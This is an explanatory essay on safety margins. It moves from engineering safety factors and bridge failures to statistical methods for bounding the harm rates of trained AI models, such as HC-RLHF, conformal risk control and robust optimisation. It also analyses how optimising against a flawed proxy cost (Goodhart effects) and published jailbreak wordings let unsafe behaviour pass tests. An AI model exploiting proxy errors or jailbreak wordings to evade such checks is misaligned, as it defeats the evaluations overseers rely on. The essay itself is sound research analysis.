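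Strength varies too. Engineers combine both kinds of variation in the reliability index β, which is the average gap between strength and load divided by the standard deviation of that gap. If load and strength vary independently,

β = (average strength − average load) / √(strength SD² + load SD²)

If the crane cable's strength averages 15 tonnes with a standard deviation of 1.2, and its load averages 10 tonnes with a standard deviation of 0.9, the denominator is √(1.44 + 0.81) = 1.5 and β is 5/1.5 = 3.33. If strength and load are both normally distributed, the cable fails about once in 2,300 loadings. If the standard deviation of the load rises to 1.6 tonnes, β falls to 2.5 and the cable fails about once in 160. The safety factor, taken as the ratio of average strength to average load, is 1.5 in both cases, but failure is about fourteen times as likely in the second.

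### How new codes inherited old judgments

A design code could ask engineers to calculate β for every beam, but most codes give them several fixed factors instead. The course page Missouri S&T's *Allowable Stresses and Loads* gives the American form, in which the structure's own weight D and the load it carries L each have a factor, and a further factor φ reduces the calculated strength R:

γ_D × D + γ_L × L < φ × R

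For a steel beam, engineers typically multiply the structure's own weight by 1.2, the load it carries by 1.6 and the beam's strength by 0.9. If the total load is 10 tonnes and 4 of them are the structure's own weight, the beam needs a strength of (4.8 + 9.6)/0.9 = 16 tonnes, an overall factor of 1.6. If 8 tonnes are the structure's own weight, the beam needs only about 14.2 tonnes, because engineers can predict that weight more accurately than the load it carries. Fidler's table already used a cruder form of the same idea, with a factor of 3 for steady loads on wrought-iron girders and 6 for moving ones.

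Code writers usually choose these partial factors by starting from structures that society already accepts. They calculate β for a range of existing designs, choose a target near the typical value, and adjust the factors until new designs have a β close to the target. For the two crane cables, a target of 3 would require an average strength of 14.5 tonnes for the cable with the steadier load and 16 tonnes for the one with the more variable load, instead of 15 for both.

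American researchers led by Bruce Ellingwood did this calibration around 1980 and chose targets of about 3 for ordinary weight, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes. These differences largely reflect what earlier codes had produced. Calibration therefore makes safety more consistent between structures of the same kind, but the overall level still comes from older practice. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), published in *The Structural Engineer*, examines how much of the modern system is science and how much is "black art".

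### Whether probabilities should replace factors

The main argument for replacing safety factors with probabilities, as the crane cables show, is that a single factor gives one structure less protection than another and may waste material on a third. Ebner complained that the load and safety factors in national rules were empirical and had hardly any physical significance. With probabilities, engineers can also see which uncertainty contributes most to the risk and whether it would be better to measure it or to add strength.

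However, the failure probabilities that matter are very small. To show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in 294,000 loadings, engineers would need to observe almost 900,000 loadings without a failure. In practice, they infer the probability from a distribution fitted to much milder loads, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Calculations of this kind also tend to leave out mistakes. *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977) assessed 23 major structural accidents and found human error to be the dominant cause. Suppose that one crane cable in a thousand has a defect that halves its strength. A cable's overall risk of failure is then about 1.4 in a thousand, mostly because of the defect. Strengthening every cable from 15 to 16 tonnes would cut the calculated risk, which ignores defects, by more than 90%, but the total risk would fall only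 to about 1.0 in a thousand. Inspecting the cables for defects would help far more. Human error is therefore a reason to distrust the calculated probability, but a larger safety factor won't necessarily solve the problem.

In *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that engineers need both. They find probability analysis useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but don't think it usually gives an objective probability of failure. Safety factors also offer some protection against dangers that have no meaningful probability. Muller and Schmid likewise expected reliability methods to spread, but thought aircraft design would still need some safety factor.

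This seems the better position for structures. The case for a safety factor is weaker when engineers have plenty of data on the loads that matter, and stronger when they are mostly worried about something missing from the model and extra strength would help.

### What happens to margins after long success

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents for patterns and picked out a series in which a well-established type of bridge suddenly failed, according to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*.

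| Year | Bridge | What engineers had not allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee | girders buckling sideways and twisting |
| 1879 | Tay | the force of a gale |
| 1907 | Quebec | buckling of compressed members |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows | movement of the deck in wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven and West Gate | buckling of thin steel plates |

Sibly and Walker argued that the engineers had made their bridges as strong as accepted methods required. They attributed the accidents to "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", as Petroski quotes them in *Past and Future Failures* (2004). An effect that hardly mattered in small bridges became decisive in larger ones, and by then designers had forgotten the limits of their methods.

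Suspension bridges are the clearest example. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied earlier bridges that wind had destroyed and protected his own with heavy decks, stiffening trusses and diagonal stay cables. *Success Through Failure* (Petroski, 2013) describes how later designers left out these protections one by one. The Williamsburg Bridge of 1903 had no stays. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 had no stays or stiffening truss, but its deck was so heavy that wind barely moved it. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge also lacked stays and a stiffening truss, and its deck was light. Brady gives its weight as under 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington. The Tacoma bridge collapsed four months after opening, in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

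No safety factor for static loads would have shown this loss of protection. The bridge met the accepted rules of its day, but its designers had removed stiffness and weight that the rules did not count toward safety. The movement of several other new suspension bridges in the wind had been a warning, but engineers disagreed about the cause, and apparently nobody feared an imminent collapse.

Something similar happened in aircraft, where the safety factor stayed at 1.5 while stronger aluminium alloys let designers use thinner parts for the same ultimate load. The alloys' resistance to repeated loading did not rise with their strength. Ebner cites tests in which a part made from one of the stronger alloys would have needed a factor of 2.3 on ordinary strength to last the required service life. American designers responded by also requiring that an aircraft survive the failure of any single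 main part.

The evidence that success generally erodes safety is weaker than these cases suggest. Sibly and Walker chose bridges that had fallen, so the series can't show how many types of bridge grew longer and lighter without disaster. The pattern is also broad. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) says Sibly's failures followed longer spans, more slender designs, greater confidence in analysis or a lower safety factor, usually in some combination. Most successful technologies would meet at least one of those conditions. The aircraft factor has also stayed at 1.5 since 1934 despite many attempts to change it.

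The roughly 30-year interval between failures is the best-known part of the theory and the least secure. The failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart, a pattern Sibly and Walker offered only as a point for discussion. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian, recalls in *Patterns of Failure* (2006) that he used the interval in 1993 to suggest that a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs directly from its towers, was the type most likely to fail next, around 2000. None did, but he then counted two swaying footbridges, in Paris in 1999 and London in 2000, as fulfilling the pattern. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that the date might still be in range, but he later excluded it because the cause was undersized plates. The prediction is hard to prove wrong because the type of bridge, the date and the definition of failure can all be changed to fit events.

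Petroski also reports an argument, which he credits to Pugsley, against aiming for no failures. If no structure ever failed, engineers would be making everything too strong and wasting resources society could use better elsewhere. Whether that is right depends on how many people a failure would kill and whether engineers could learn the same lesson from a test.

### What carries over to trained policies

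AI developers can copy some of these habits. They can write down which errors a training margin is meant to absorb, so that the people who estimate the harm rate and the people who choose the test prompts don't both rely on the same 0.02. They can accept a smaller margin if they add controls after deployment, as NASA did with its launch-day software. They can also track protection that the measured harm rate doesn't reflect. A new model that can use more tools than the last one, or faces fewer human checks, may be more dangerous at the same harm rate.

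The specific safety factors engineers chose don't transfer to AI. The Air Corps could settle on 1.5 because it had many similar aircraft flying at about two thirds of their design loads. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in size, training data and abilities at once, so the previous model's safety record is weaker evidence about the new one. Copies of a model are also more alike than copies of an aircraft. Aircraft parts vary in thickness, so an overload may break one aircraft but not another, while a prompt that defeats one copy of a model will probably work on every other copy.

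Physics also lets engineers rank loads by severity. A cable that holds 15 tonnes will hold 10 under the same conditions, so one destructive test covers every smaller load of that kind. Prompts have no such ranking, so a chatbot that refuses a blatant request for a dangerous recipe may still answer a milder-looking version, and thousands of refusals don't establish how it will respond to the next wording. But a failed test doesn't destroy the model, so developers can attack the same policy millions of times.

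Most loads on a structure, such as wind, also aren't aimed at its weak point. But people who want harmful answers try different wordings to find one that works, and training itself can push a policy toward harms that its cost model misses. Suppose a weakness appears in one ordinary conversation in a million. It adds almost nothing to the average harm rate, so a developer who tests on random conversations would probably never see it. Once somebody publishes a wording that triggers the weakness, others can use it at will. If one conversation in twenty then uses it, the harm rate rises by up to 0.05, more than twice the chatbot's training margin of 0.02.

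## Setting a margin from measured error

An AI developer who can measure the right cost on a sample of conversations can calculate the margin from the likely sampling error. Bridge and aircraft engineers mostly settled on a safety factor first and worked out later what it covered.

### Upper confidence bounds

Suppose the developer runs a chatbot on 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds 80 harmful ones. The measured harm rate is 0.08, but the true rate could be higher. An upper confidence bound adds an allowance for bad luck, chosen so that the bound falls below the true rate in at most a small share δ of samples. The usual formula comes from Student's t-test:

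bound = mean + t × SD / √m

Here m is the number of test conversations and SD is the standard deviation of the cost across conversations. For δ = 5% and a large sample, t is about 1.65. The bound for this chatbot is 0.094, so the chatbot meets a limit of 0.10. With the same measured rate on only 400 conversations, the bound would be 0.102 and the chatbot would fail.

This formula relies on the sample mean being roughly normally distributed. Two others don't. Hoeffding's inequality needs only a known range for the cost, and its allowance is the range times √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). The Clopper–Pearson bound works directly from a count of yes-or-no outcomes. The three formulas permit different numbers of harmful conversations when the limit is 0.10 and δ is 5%:

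| Formula | Harmful conversations allowed in 1,000 | Gap below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 85 | 0.015 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 84 | 0.016 |
| Hoeffding | 61 | 0.039 |

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest standard deviation that a cost between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.5, while the actual standard deviation here is about 0.27. For a plain harm rate, Clopper–Pearson is the better default because it gives a margin nearly as small as Student's t does, without needing the normal approximation.

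The training margin has to be larger than the gap in the table. A chatbot with a true harm rate of 0.085 would pass the t-test only about half the time, because its measured rate is about as likely to land above 0.085 as below it. To pass nine times in ten, it would need a true rate of about 0.075, so the training margin would be 0.025. Of that margin, 0.015 protects users from an unsafe chatbot that passes by luck, and the remaining 0.01 reduces the developer's risk of wasting a training run.

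### Algorithms that can decline to return a policy

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general framework around tests of this kind. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a fictional character, if it satisfies

P(the policy it returns violates the limit) ≤ δ

The only randomness in this statement is in the data the algorithm receives, so the guarantee describes the algorithm before it sees any data. A particular policy it returns is either safe or not. If the evidence is too weak, the algorithm returns "no solution found", which the framework counts as safe. The developer still has to run some model then, and the old one may not meet the limit either.

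One of their experiments used a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and a new policy counted as unsafe if it made low blood sugar more common than the initial policy did. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed unsafe policies, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it could find improvements with one to five months of data.

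*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, published in June 2025, applies the framework to language models. The method, HC-RLHF, starts from Safe RLHF, with its separate reward and cost models, and has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a smaller safety set. One experiment used 72,000 for training and 4,000 for safety.
2. Train the model for reward, while keeping the mean cost plus K standard deviations within the limit.
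3. Run the finished model on the safety set and calculate the Student's t upper bound on its average cost, with δ = 10%.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The guarantee comes entirely from steps 3 and 4. Training never uses the safety prompts, so the costs measured on them are fresh evidence about the finished model, however it was trained. A poor choice of K can make the algorithm return nothing or an overly cautious model, but the probability that an unsafe model passes is still at most δ.

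The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the safety prompts. It also assumes that average cost is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" when it relies on reasonable but false assumptions such as normality.

Retrying weakens the protection. A developer who gets "no solution found" will be tempted to change something and test again. Even with new safety prompts each time, the chance of releasing an unsafe model could reach 41% over five attempts. Keeping it to 10% would require a δ of about 2% per attempt. Reusing the same prompts is worse, because the developer starts to fit the model to the test.

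### Why the training bound is inflated

The multiple K in step 2 is

K = 4 × t/√B + 2 × t/√n

where B is the number of responses in a training batch and n is the number of safety prompts. Without the 4 and the 2, each term would be an ordinary confidence allowance for a sample of that size. The HC-RLHF researchers report that these two values balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

They inflate the allowance because of a selection problem that Vaswani and colleagues also faced. Training favours versions of the model with low measured cost, and some of those measurements are low only by chance. If a developer measures 20 equally safe policies, each with a standard error of 0.01, the lowest measurement will be about 0.019 below the true rate on average.

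The factor of 2 also has a simple interpretation, although the researchers don't give it. One allowance of t/√n satisfies the final test, and a second gives the model a 90% chance of passing it.

The resulting training margin is roughly 25 to 50 times the allowance required for the final test. With 4,000 safety prompts, the second term of K is about 0.04. The first term is about 0.9 if B counts the 32 responses that each processor handled at a time, or about 0.5 if it counts all 128 across the four processors. K is therefore between about 0.5 and 1, while the final test requires an allowance of only 0.02 standard deviations.

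Batch noise doesn't fully explain the margin, because the software estimated the mean and standard deviation from the latest 256 responses on each processor, or about 1,000 in all. Much of the margin is a precaution, and the researchers found its size by trial and error.

The same K would not work for every cost measure. In the two-policy example, each conversation has a cost of either 0 or 1. With K = 0.5 and a limit of 0.10, the harm rate would have to be about 0.024 or less, so even the cautious policy, with a rate of 0.05, would fail. A developer who changes the cost measure has to choose the scaling factors again.

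### What the HC-RLHF experiments found

The researchers ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, drawing 1,000 training examples each time. The permitted failure rate was 10%, and the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence, which is only just within the limit. But the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials include no example of the test rejecting a bad model.

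A second experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model, used cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Both methods met the first three limits. At −9 and −12, ordinary Safe RLHF failed and HC-RLHF passed, with a single trial at each limit. A larger margin should have this effect, but one trial can't establish how often it does. (The published pseudocode also compares the upper bound with zero, whatever the limit. For the stricter limits the test has to subtract the limit first, as the paper's own definition of safety does.)

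A language model compared the helpfulness of the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. HC-RLHF won 55%, tied 15% and lost 30%. If the methods were equally helpful, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. On harmlessness, HC-RLHF won 46%, tied 25% and lost 29%. This is weaker evidence, since a split that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if the methods were equally harmless.

The gain in helpfulness is odd, because a tighter limit can't raise the best achievable reward. But the two methods also used different training algorithms. As Pandit and colleagues describe, Safe RLHF trains with proximal policy optimisation, while HC-RLHF uses an algorithm that generates two responses to each prompt and scores each against the other. The researchers call the safety constraint the key distinction, but the change of algorithm could account for much or all of the extra helpfulness. A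 cleaner experiment would run HC-RLHF's algorithm with and without the inflated bound.

The trials also used low scores from the cost model that had guided training as their measure of safety. An error in that model would affect training, the safety test and the final evaluation, and no confidence bound on its scores would reveal it.

Even the zero point of this cost model is doubtful. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model with terms that made it score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below. The HC-RLHF researchers left out those terms and trained only on comparisons between answers. Adding 5 to every score would leave those comparisons unchanged, so a limit of zero no longer separates safe answers from harmful ones.

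### Three other ways to turn uncertainty into a margin

Conformal risk control, chance constraints and robust optimisation each put a different condition on the policy. In the table, b is the limit on average cost, B is the largest possible cost of one case, and c is a threshold for a single case.

| Method | Condition | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | (sum of n measured costs + B) / (n + 1) ≤ b | cases are exchangeable, and a stricter setting never raises any cost | the next case has an expected cost of at most b |
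| Chance constraint | P(cost > c) ≤ α | the distribution is known, or a sample represents it | at most a share α of cases exceed c |
| Robust optimisation | C(π) ≤ b for every possibility in a set U | the truth lies in U | no violation, as long as the truth lies in U |

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) adjusts a single setting, such as a classifier's threshold, after training. It chooses the least strict value that meets the condition in the table. "Exchangeable" means that the order of the cases carries no information, so the next case is like the measured ones.

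The proof adds the next case to the n measured ones and assumes it has the worst possible cost, B. If the average of all n + 1 costs is still within the limit, so is the real average. By exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected cost is within the limit. The developer has to choose the setting without seeing the next case, but assuming a cost of B can only make the choice stricter, and stricter settings never raise a cost.

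With 1,000 conversations and a limit of 0.10, this method allows 99 harmful ones, while the t-test allows 85. The margin is so small because the guarantee averages over all the samples the developer might have drawn. Some of those samples lead to a setting that is too strict or too lenient.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to set a threshold so that a model would miss at most 10% of the area of growths in the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the miss rates were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the target, although some of the spread comes from the limited number of test images.

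A company that sets separate thresholds for hundreds of customers could reasonably accept this, since the errors would largely cancel out. But a developer who calibrates one model and deploys it for a year has nearly a 50% chance of exceeding the limit, usually by a little, and would do better with a confidence bound.

The requirement that stricter settings never raise a cost is also easy to break. Suppose a filter lets through 100 answers, 10 of them harmful. A stricter filter blocks 2 of the harmful answers and 40 of the harmless ones. Fewer harmful answers get through, but their share rises from 10% to 14% (8 of 58). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when costs can rise like this, the method's expected cost can come arbitrarily close to B.

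*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces this requirement with stability, meaning roughly that the chosen setting doesn't depend much on any one data point. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to control the policy itself. They start with a safe policy and a new policy trained for reward, and cap how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one. As the cap rises, the new policy goes from staying close to the safe policy to acting almost freely.

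Prinster and colleagues set the cap by reweighting the safe policy's data to estimate the risk under each possible cap. They start at the lowest cap, raise it step by step, and stop before the first one whose estimated risk, with an allowance added, exceeds the limit. Picking the highest cap that looks safe would favour caps whose risk was underestimated, the problem that led the HC-RLHF researchers to inflate their training bound. The method guarantees a risk no higher than the limit plus a term that grows with how much the cap would move if one data point changed.

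In a task that imitates the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of proposals soon became infeasible when training was uncontrolled. Moderate control of this risk slightly improved the final designs, probably because the system wasted fewer trials on proposals that could not work. A margin can therefore offset some of the performance it gives up when unsafe actions are also useless. However, the exact weights required too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

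### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits how often something bad happens instead of its average size. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information*, trace the idea to early work by Charnes and Cooper, who published it in the 1950s. A developer can apply it to the error in a measured harm rate, by requiring that the true rate exceed the limit with probability at most α. With one limit, the answer is simply a quantile of the error distribution:

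Δ = the value that the error exceeds with probability α

If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, then Δ is 0.016 for α = 5% and 0.023 for α = 1%. The problem becomes much harder to compute when several limits must all hold at once. Thomas and colleagues make the more basic objection that developers often don't know the distribution.

Researchers in chemical process control avoid this problem by simulating the whole process. They call the training margin a backoff, and *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) adds one to each constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) runs the trained policy many times and applies the Clopper–Pearson formula to the share of runs that meet every constraint. With this formula, 59 runs without a violation are enough to show with 95% confidence that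 the policy meets every constraint in at least 95% of runs.

*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) then searches for the smallest backoffs that still give the required probability of meeting the constraints. The method measures the finished policy directly, so the developer doesn't have to work out how far training overshoots. It requires an accurate simulator and repeated training of the policy, which would be expensive for a large language model.

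The same kind of constraint can apply to individual prompts. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tune a language model on a new task while allowing at most 5% of safety examples to get worse. An example counts as worse if the model's negative log-probability for the safe answer rises by more than 0.1.

Training can't smoothly follow a count of the examples whose loss rises by more than 0.1, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a penalty that is never smaller. With their settings, the penalty for each example is ten times the rise in its loss, or zero if the loss falls. Keeping the average penalty within the 5% limit then requires an average rise of at most 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. If every example's loss rose by 0.01, none would come near the 0.1 threshold, but the constraint would still fail. The penalty therefore adds a hidden margin,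 and a developer who saw only the 5% limit and the 0.1 threshold would underestimate how strict training was. Entesari and Fazlyab also suggest an explicit buffer to cover the noise from estimating the constraint on small batches.

In a severe test, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful and the rest taught mathematics. Before fine-tuning, one model with 4 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 35% of test prompts. After fine-tuning without the constraint, it gave harmful answers to 64% and solved 63% of the mathematics problems. With the constraint, it gave harmful answers to 36% and solved 27% of the problems.

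The constraint limits how far safety can fall below the starting model's level, so a model that starts out unsafe can stay unsafe. Another model began with 79% of its answers harmful and stayed close to that figure with the constraint in place.

### Robust optimisation

Robust optimisation replaces probabilities with a list or range of possibilities, and the policy must meet the limit in all of them. The resulting loss of reward is called the price of robustness.

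In the two-policy example, suppose the developer knows only that the free policy's harm rate is between 0.27 and 0.33. A robust developer assumes 0.33, so the best mixture uses the free policy for about 18% of conversations instead of 20%. This lowers the reward by 0.13, from 5.2 to 5.07. The mixture is certain to meet the limit if the true rate is 0.33 or less, but there is no guarantee if the rate is 0.35.

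The margin depends largely on which possible errors the developer guards against. Suppose a chatbot's harm rate is the average over 25 equally common topics, and each topic's measured rate could be off by up to 0.05. A developer who guards against all 25 measured rates being 0.05 too low at once needs a margin of 0.05, and only the cautious policy meets the constraint with that margin.

If the errors are independent and average zero, such a coincidence is extremely unlikely. The developer can then require the limit to hold only when the square root of the sum of the squared errors stays within a set bound. To keep the chance of a violation below 5%, a standard formula sets the margin at √(−2 ln 0.05), or about 2.45, times the combined scale of the 25 errors, which is 0.01 here. The margin falls to about 0.024, and the price of robustness falls from 1.2 to about 0.6.

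Independence is a strong assumption, however. If the same grader misjudges sarcasm in every topic, all 25 errors will go in the same direction, and the developer will need the larger margin.

### Choosing the margin by its expected loss

All of these methods leave the developer to pick a probability, such as 5% or 10%, or a set of possibilities. A decision rule can derive the margin from what is at stake instead. The following version is an illustration, not an established standard. It chooses the training margin Δ that minimises

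λΔ + H × P(error > Δ)

The first term is the reward given up, where the multiplier λ is the reward lost per unit of tightening. In the second term, H is the harm from exceeding the limit, in units of reward, and the error is the true harm rate minus the estimated rate.

Increasing Δ is worthwhile until the extra reward it loses equals the expected harm it prevents. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of σ, this happens at

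Δ = σ × √(2 ln(H / (2.507 λσ)))

where 2.507 is √(2π). In the two-policy example, λ is 24. With σ = 0.01 and H = 5, the best margin is about 0.021, or 2.1 standard deviations. (This ratio of margin to standard deviation plays the same role as the reliability index for a structure.) The margin loses 0.49 in reward and leaves a 2% chance of exceeding the limit. If H is below about 0.6, the formula has no solution and the best margin is zero.

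Making H ten times larger raises the margin only from 0.021 to 0.030, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. Doubling the error raises it more, from 0.021 to 0.034 at H = 5. Developers who can't agree on H within a factor of ten may therefore still roughly agree on the margin, provided they know how large the error is.

The developer can also use the rule to decide whether more testing is worthwhile. At H = 5, halving the standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the total expected loss from 1.04 to 0.59. This reduction requires about four times as many test conversations, and the developer can compare the cost of the extra conversations with the gain of 0.45 in reward.

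The shape of the error distribution matters more when the stakes are higher. The heavy-tailed column below uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation as the normal distribution.

| Harm H | Normal error, SD 0.01 | Heavy-tailed error, SD 0.01 | Normal error, SD 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.055 |
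| 500 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.069 |

At H = 5, the best margin is slightly smaller when errors are heavy-tailed. For a given standard deviation, a heavy-tailed distribution has more small errors as well as more extreme ones, and the small errors matter most when the stakes are low. At H = 500, the extreme errors matter most, and the best margin is 0.060 instead of 0.037. No policy in the example can provide a margin above 0.05, so the developer would have to use the cautious policy alone.

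Wrongly assuming a normal distribution is risky for the same reason. A developer with H = 50 would choose a margin of 0.030 and expect to exceed the limit about 0.15% of the time. With the heavy-tailed error, the actual chance is about 0.7%, nearly five times as high.

The rule treats small and large breaches of the limit as equally bad. If harm instead grows in proportion to the excess, at a rate of h per unit, the best margin makes the probability of exceeding the limit equal to λ/h. This is a chance constraint with α = λ/h, so a developer who picks α = 5% implicitly weights harm above the limit 20 times as heavily as the reward given up to prevent it. With λ = 24, exceeding the limit by 0.01 would then be as bad as losing 4.8 in reward. If that seems far too low or too high, 5% is the wrong choice.

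For an average over many ordinary conversations, the normal approximation is usually good, but it fails when a few rare cases account for much of the cost. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 does a thousand times as much damage as an ordinary harmful one. Such conversations add 0.1 to the average cost, as much as the whole limit. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of including none of them, and then the measured mean and standard deviation are both too low, so the upper bound from the t-test doesn't account for them. Hoeffding's inequality would allow for them, but with costs ranging from 0 to 1,000 it would require a margin of about 39.

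Rare catastrophic events like these are one reason *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* limits more than just the average cost. The additional limits help only if the events appear in the data. In this example, the developer would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

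## What a margin can do when the measured cost is not the true one

Confidence bounds account for the uncertainty from limited testing, but not for errors in the cost measure. Suppose the limit on a chatbot's harm rate is 0.10 and its true rate is 0.12, but the classifier that grades its answers misses one harmful answer in three, so the measured rate is 0.08. The upper bound is 0.094 with 1,000 test conversations and 0.081 with 100,000, so more testing makes the developer more confident that an unsafe chatbot meets the limit.

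The classifier's verdict is a proxy cost, a measurable stand-in for the harm the developer cares about. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes hazards that the cost leaves out from hazards that it includes but underestimates. A margin can't help with the first kind. If the cost counts only insults, for example, dangerous medical advice doesn't raise it. Underestimation is easier to handle if it is consistent. A developer who knows that the classifier always misses a third of harmful answers can limit the measured rate to 0.067, which corresponds to a true rate of 0.10.

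A proxy can also overstate harm. Pandit and colleagues point out that a cost model trained on rankings has to score one of two answers as worse even when both are harmless. In an example they chose, the Safe RLHF cost model scored a harmless answer about a jailbreak scene in a book at 0.80, on the unsafe side, while their own model scored it at 0.05. With errors like this, a tighter limit removes harmless answers and may leave harmful ones in place.

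### How selection makes a proxy too optimistic

A proxy that classifies most policies correctly can still be wrong about many of the ones it approves. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate policies, 100 safe and 900 unsafe. The proxy classifies every safe policy correctly but labels one in ten unsafe policies as safe. It classifies 91% of the candidates correctly, but 90 of the 190 policies it approves, or 47%, are unsafe.

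Choosing policies for their low measured cost creates a selection effect, because it favours both policies that are safe and policies whose harm the proxy underestimates. HC-RLHF's inflated training bound deals with a similar problem caused by small samples. In that case, testing the policy on fresh conversations reveals its real average score, but this doesn't correct a faulty proxy, which makes the same mistake on the new conversations.

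Choosing the policy with the highest reward makes the problem worse when harmful answers are also useful. If the 90 unsafe policies that pass tend to get higher rewards than the 100 safe ones, the chosen policy is probably unsafe.

### The margin when errors are normal

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a model in which the measure equals the true goal plus an independent error. The same model works for costs. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the developer can calculate how much margin the selection effect requires.

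Suppose the true cost of the candidate policies is normally distributed, with mean μ and variance τ². The proxy reading is the true cost plus an independent normal error with mean zero and variance σ². Among policies with a reading of p, the expected true cost is

μ + (p − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the share of the variation in measured cost that comes from real differences between policies. If σ² equals τ², the fraction is one half, so a policy whose measured cost is 6 below the mean has a true cost 3 below it on average.

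To find the reading that gives an expected true cost of c, where c is below μ, set the expression equal to c and solve for p:

p = c − (μ − c) × σ²/τ²

The training margin is therefore (μ − c)σ²/τ². The example uses a mean of 5 and a target of 2, and the last column of the table assumes τ = 1.

| σ²/τ² | Correlation of proxy with true cost | Reading required | Margin | Share of candidates that read this low |
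|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −1 | 3 | 1 in 90,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.71 requires a margin as large as the improvement the developer wants, and makes suitable policies much harder to find.

The required margin grows with the distance between the target and the mean, so a fixed margin gives less protection as the target becomes stricter. Starting from safer candidates reduces the required margin because their mean is closer to the target. If their mean were 3 instead of 5, the margin in the last row would be 1 instead of 3.

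With these margins, the true cost averages 2, so about half the policies with the required measured cost exceed 2. A developer who wants a 95% chance that the chosen policy's true cost is at most 2 needs a larger margin. With τ = 1, the margin must rise from 0.75 to about 1.7 when σ² is 0.25, and from 3 to about 5.3 when σ² is 1.

To use the formula, the developer has to estimate μ, τ² and σ², for example by having experts grade a sample of policies. But these estimates describe ordinary policies, while training searches for unusual ones. The formula works only if the errors follow the same pattern at measured costs far below any the experts have checked.

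### When errors are heavy-tailed

If the errors in the measured cost are heavy-tailed, there may be no margin that works, because a very low measured cost is more likely to come from one huge error than from an exceptionally safe policy.

In the table below, the true cost still has a mean of 5, and the true cost and the error each still have a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error again follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

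| Proxy reading | Expected true cost, normal error | Expected true cost, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| −5 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

A lower measured cost always means a safer policy on average if the measurement errors are normal, but not if they are heavy-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, the expected true cost falls to a minimum of about 3.5 at a measured cost near 2, then rises back toward the mean as the measured cost falls further. No measured cost gives an expected true cost of 2, and a developer who keeps tightening the limit ends up with policies hardly safer than an average candidate.

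Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to its starting average as the required proxy score rises without limit. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit instead.

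El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that some heavy-tailed errors make further selection harmful as well as useless. They give a rough rule for how selective to be. When the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half of candidates can already be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

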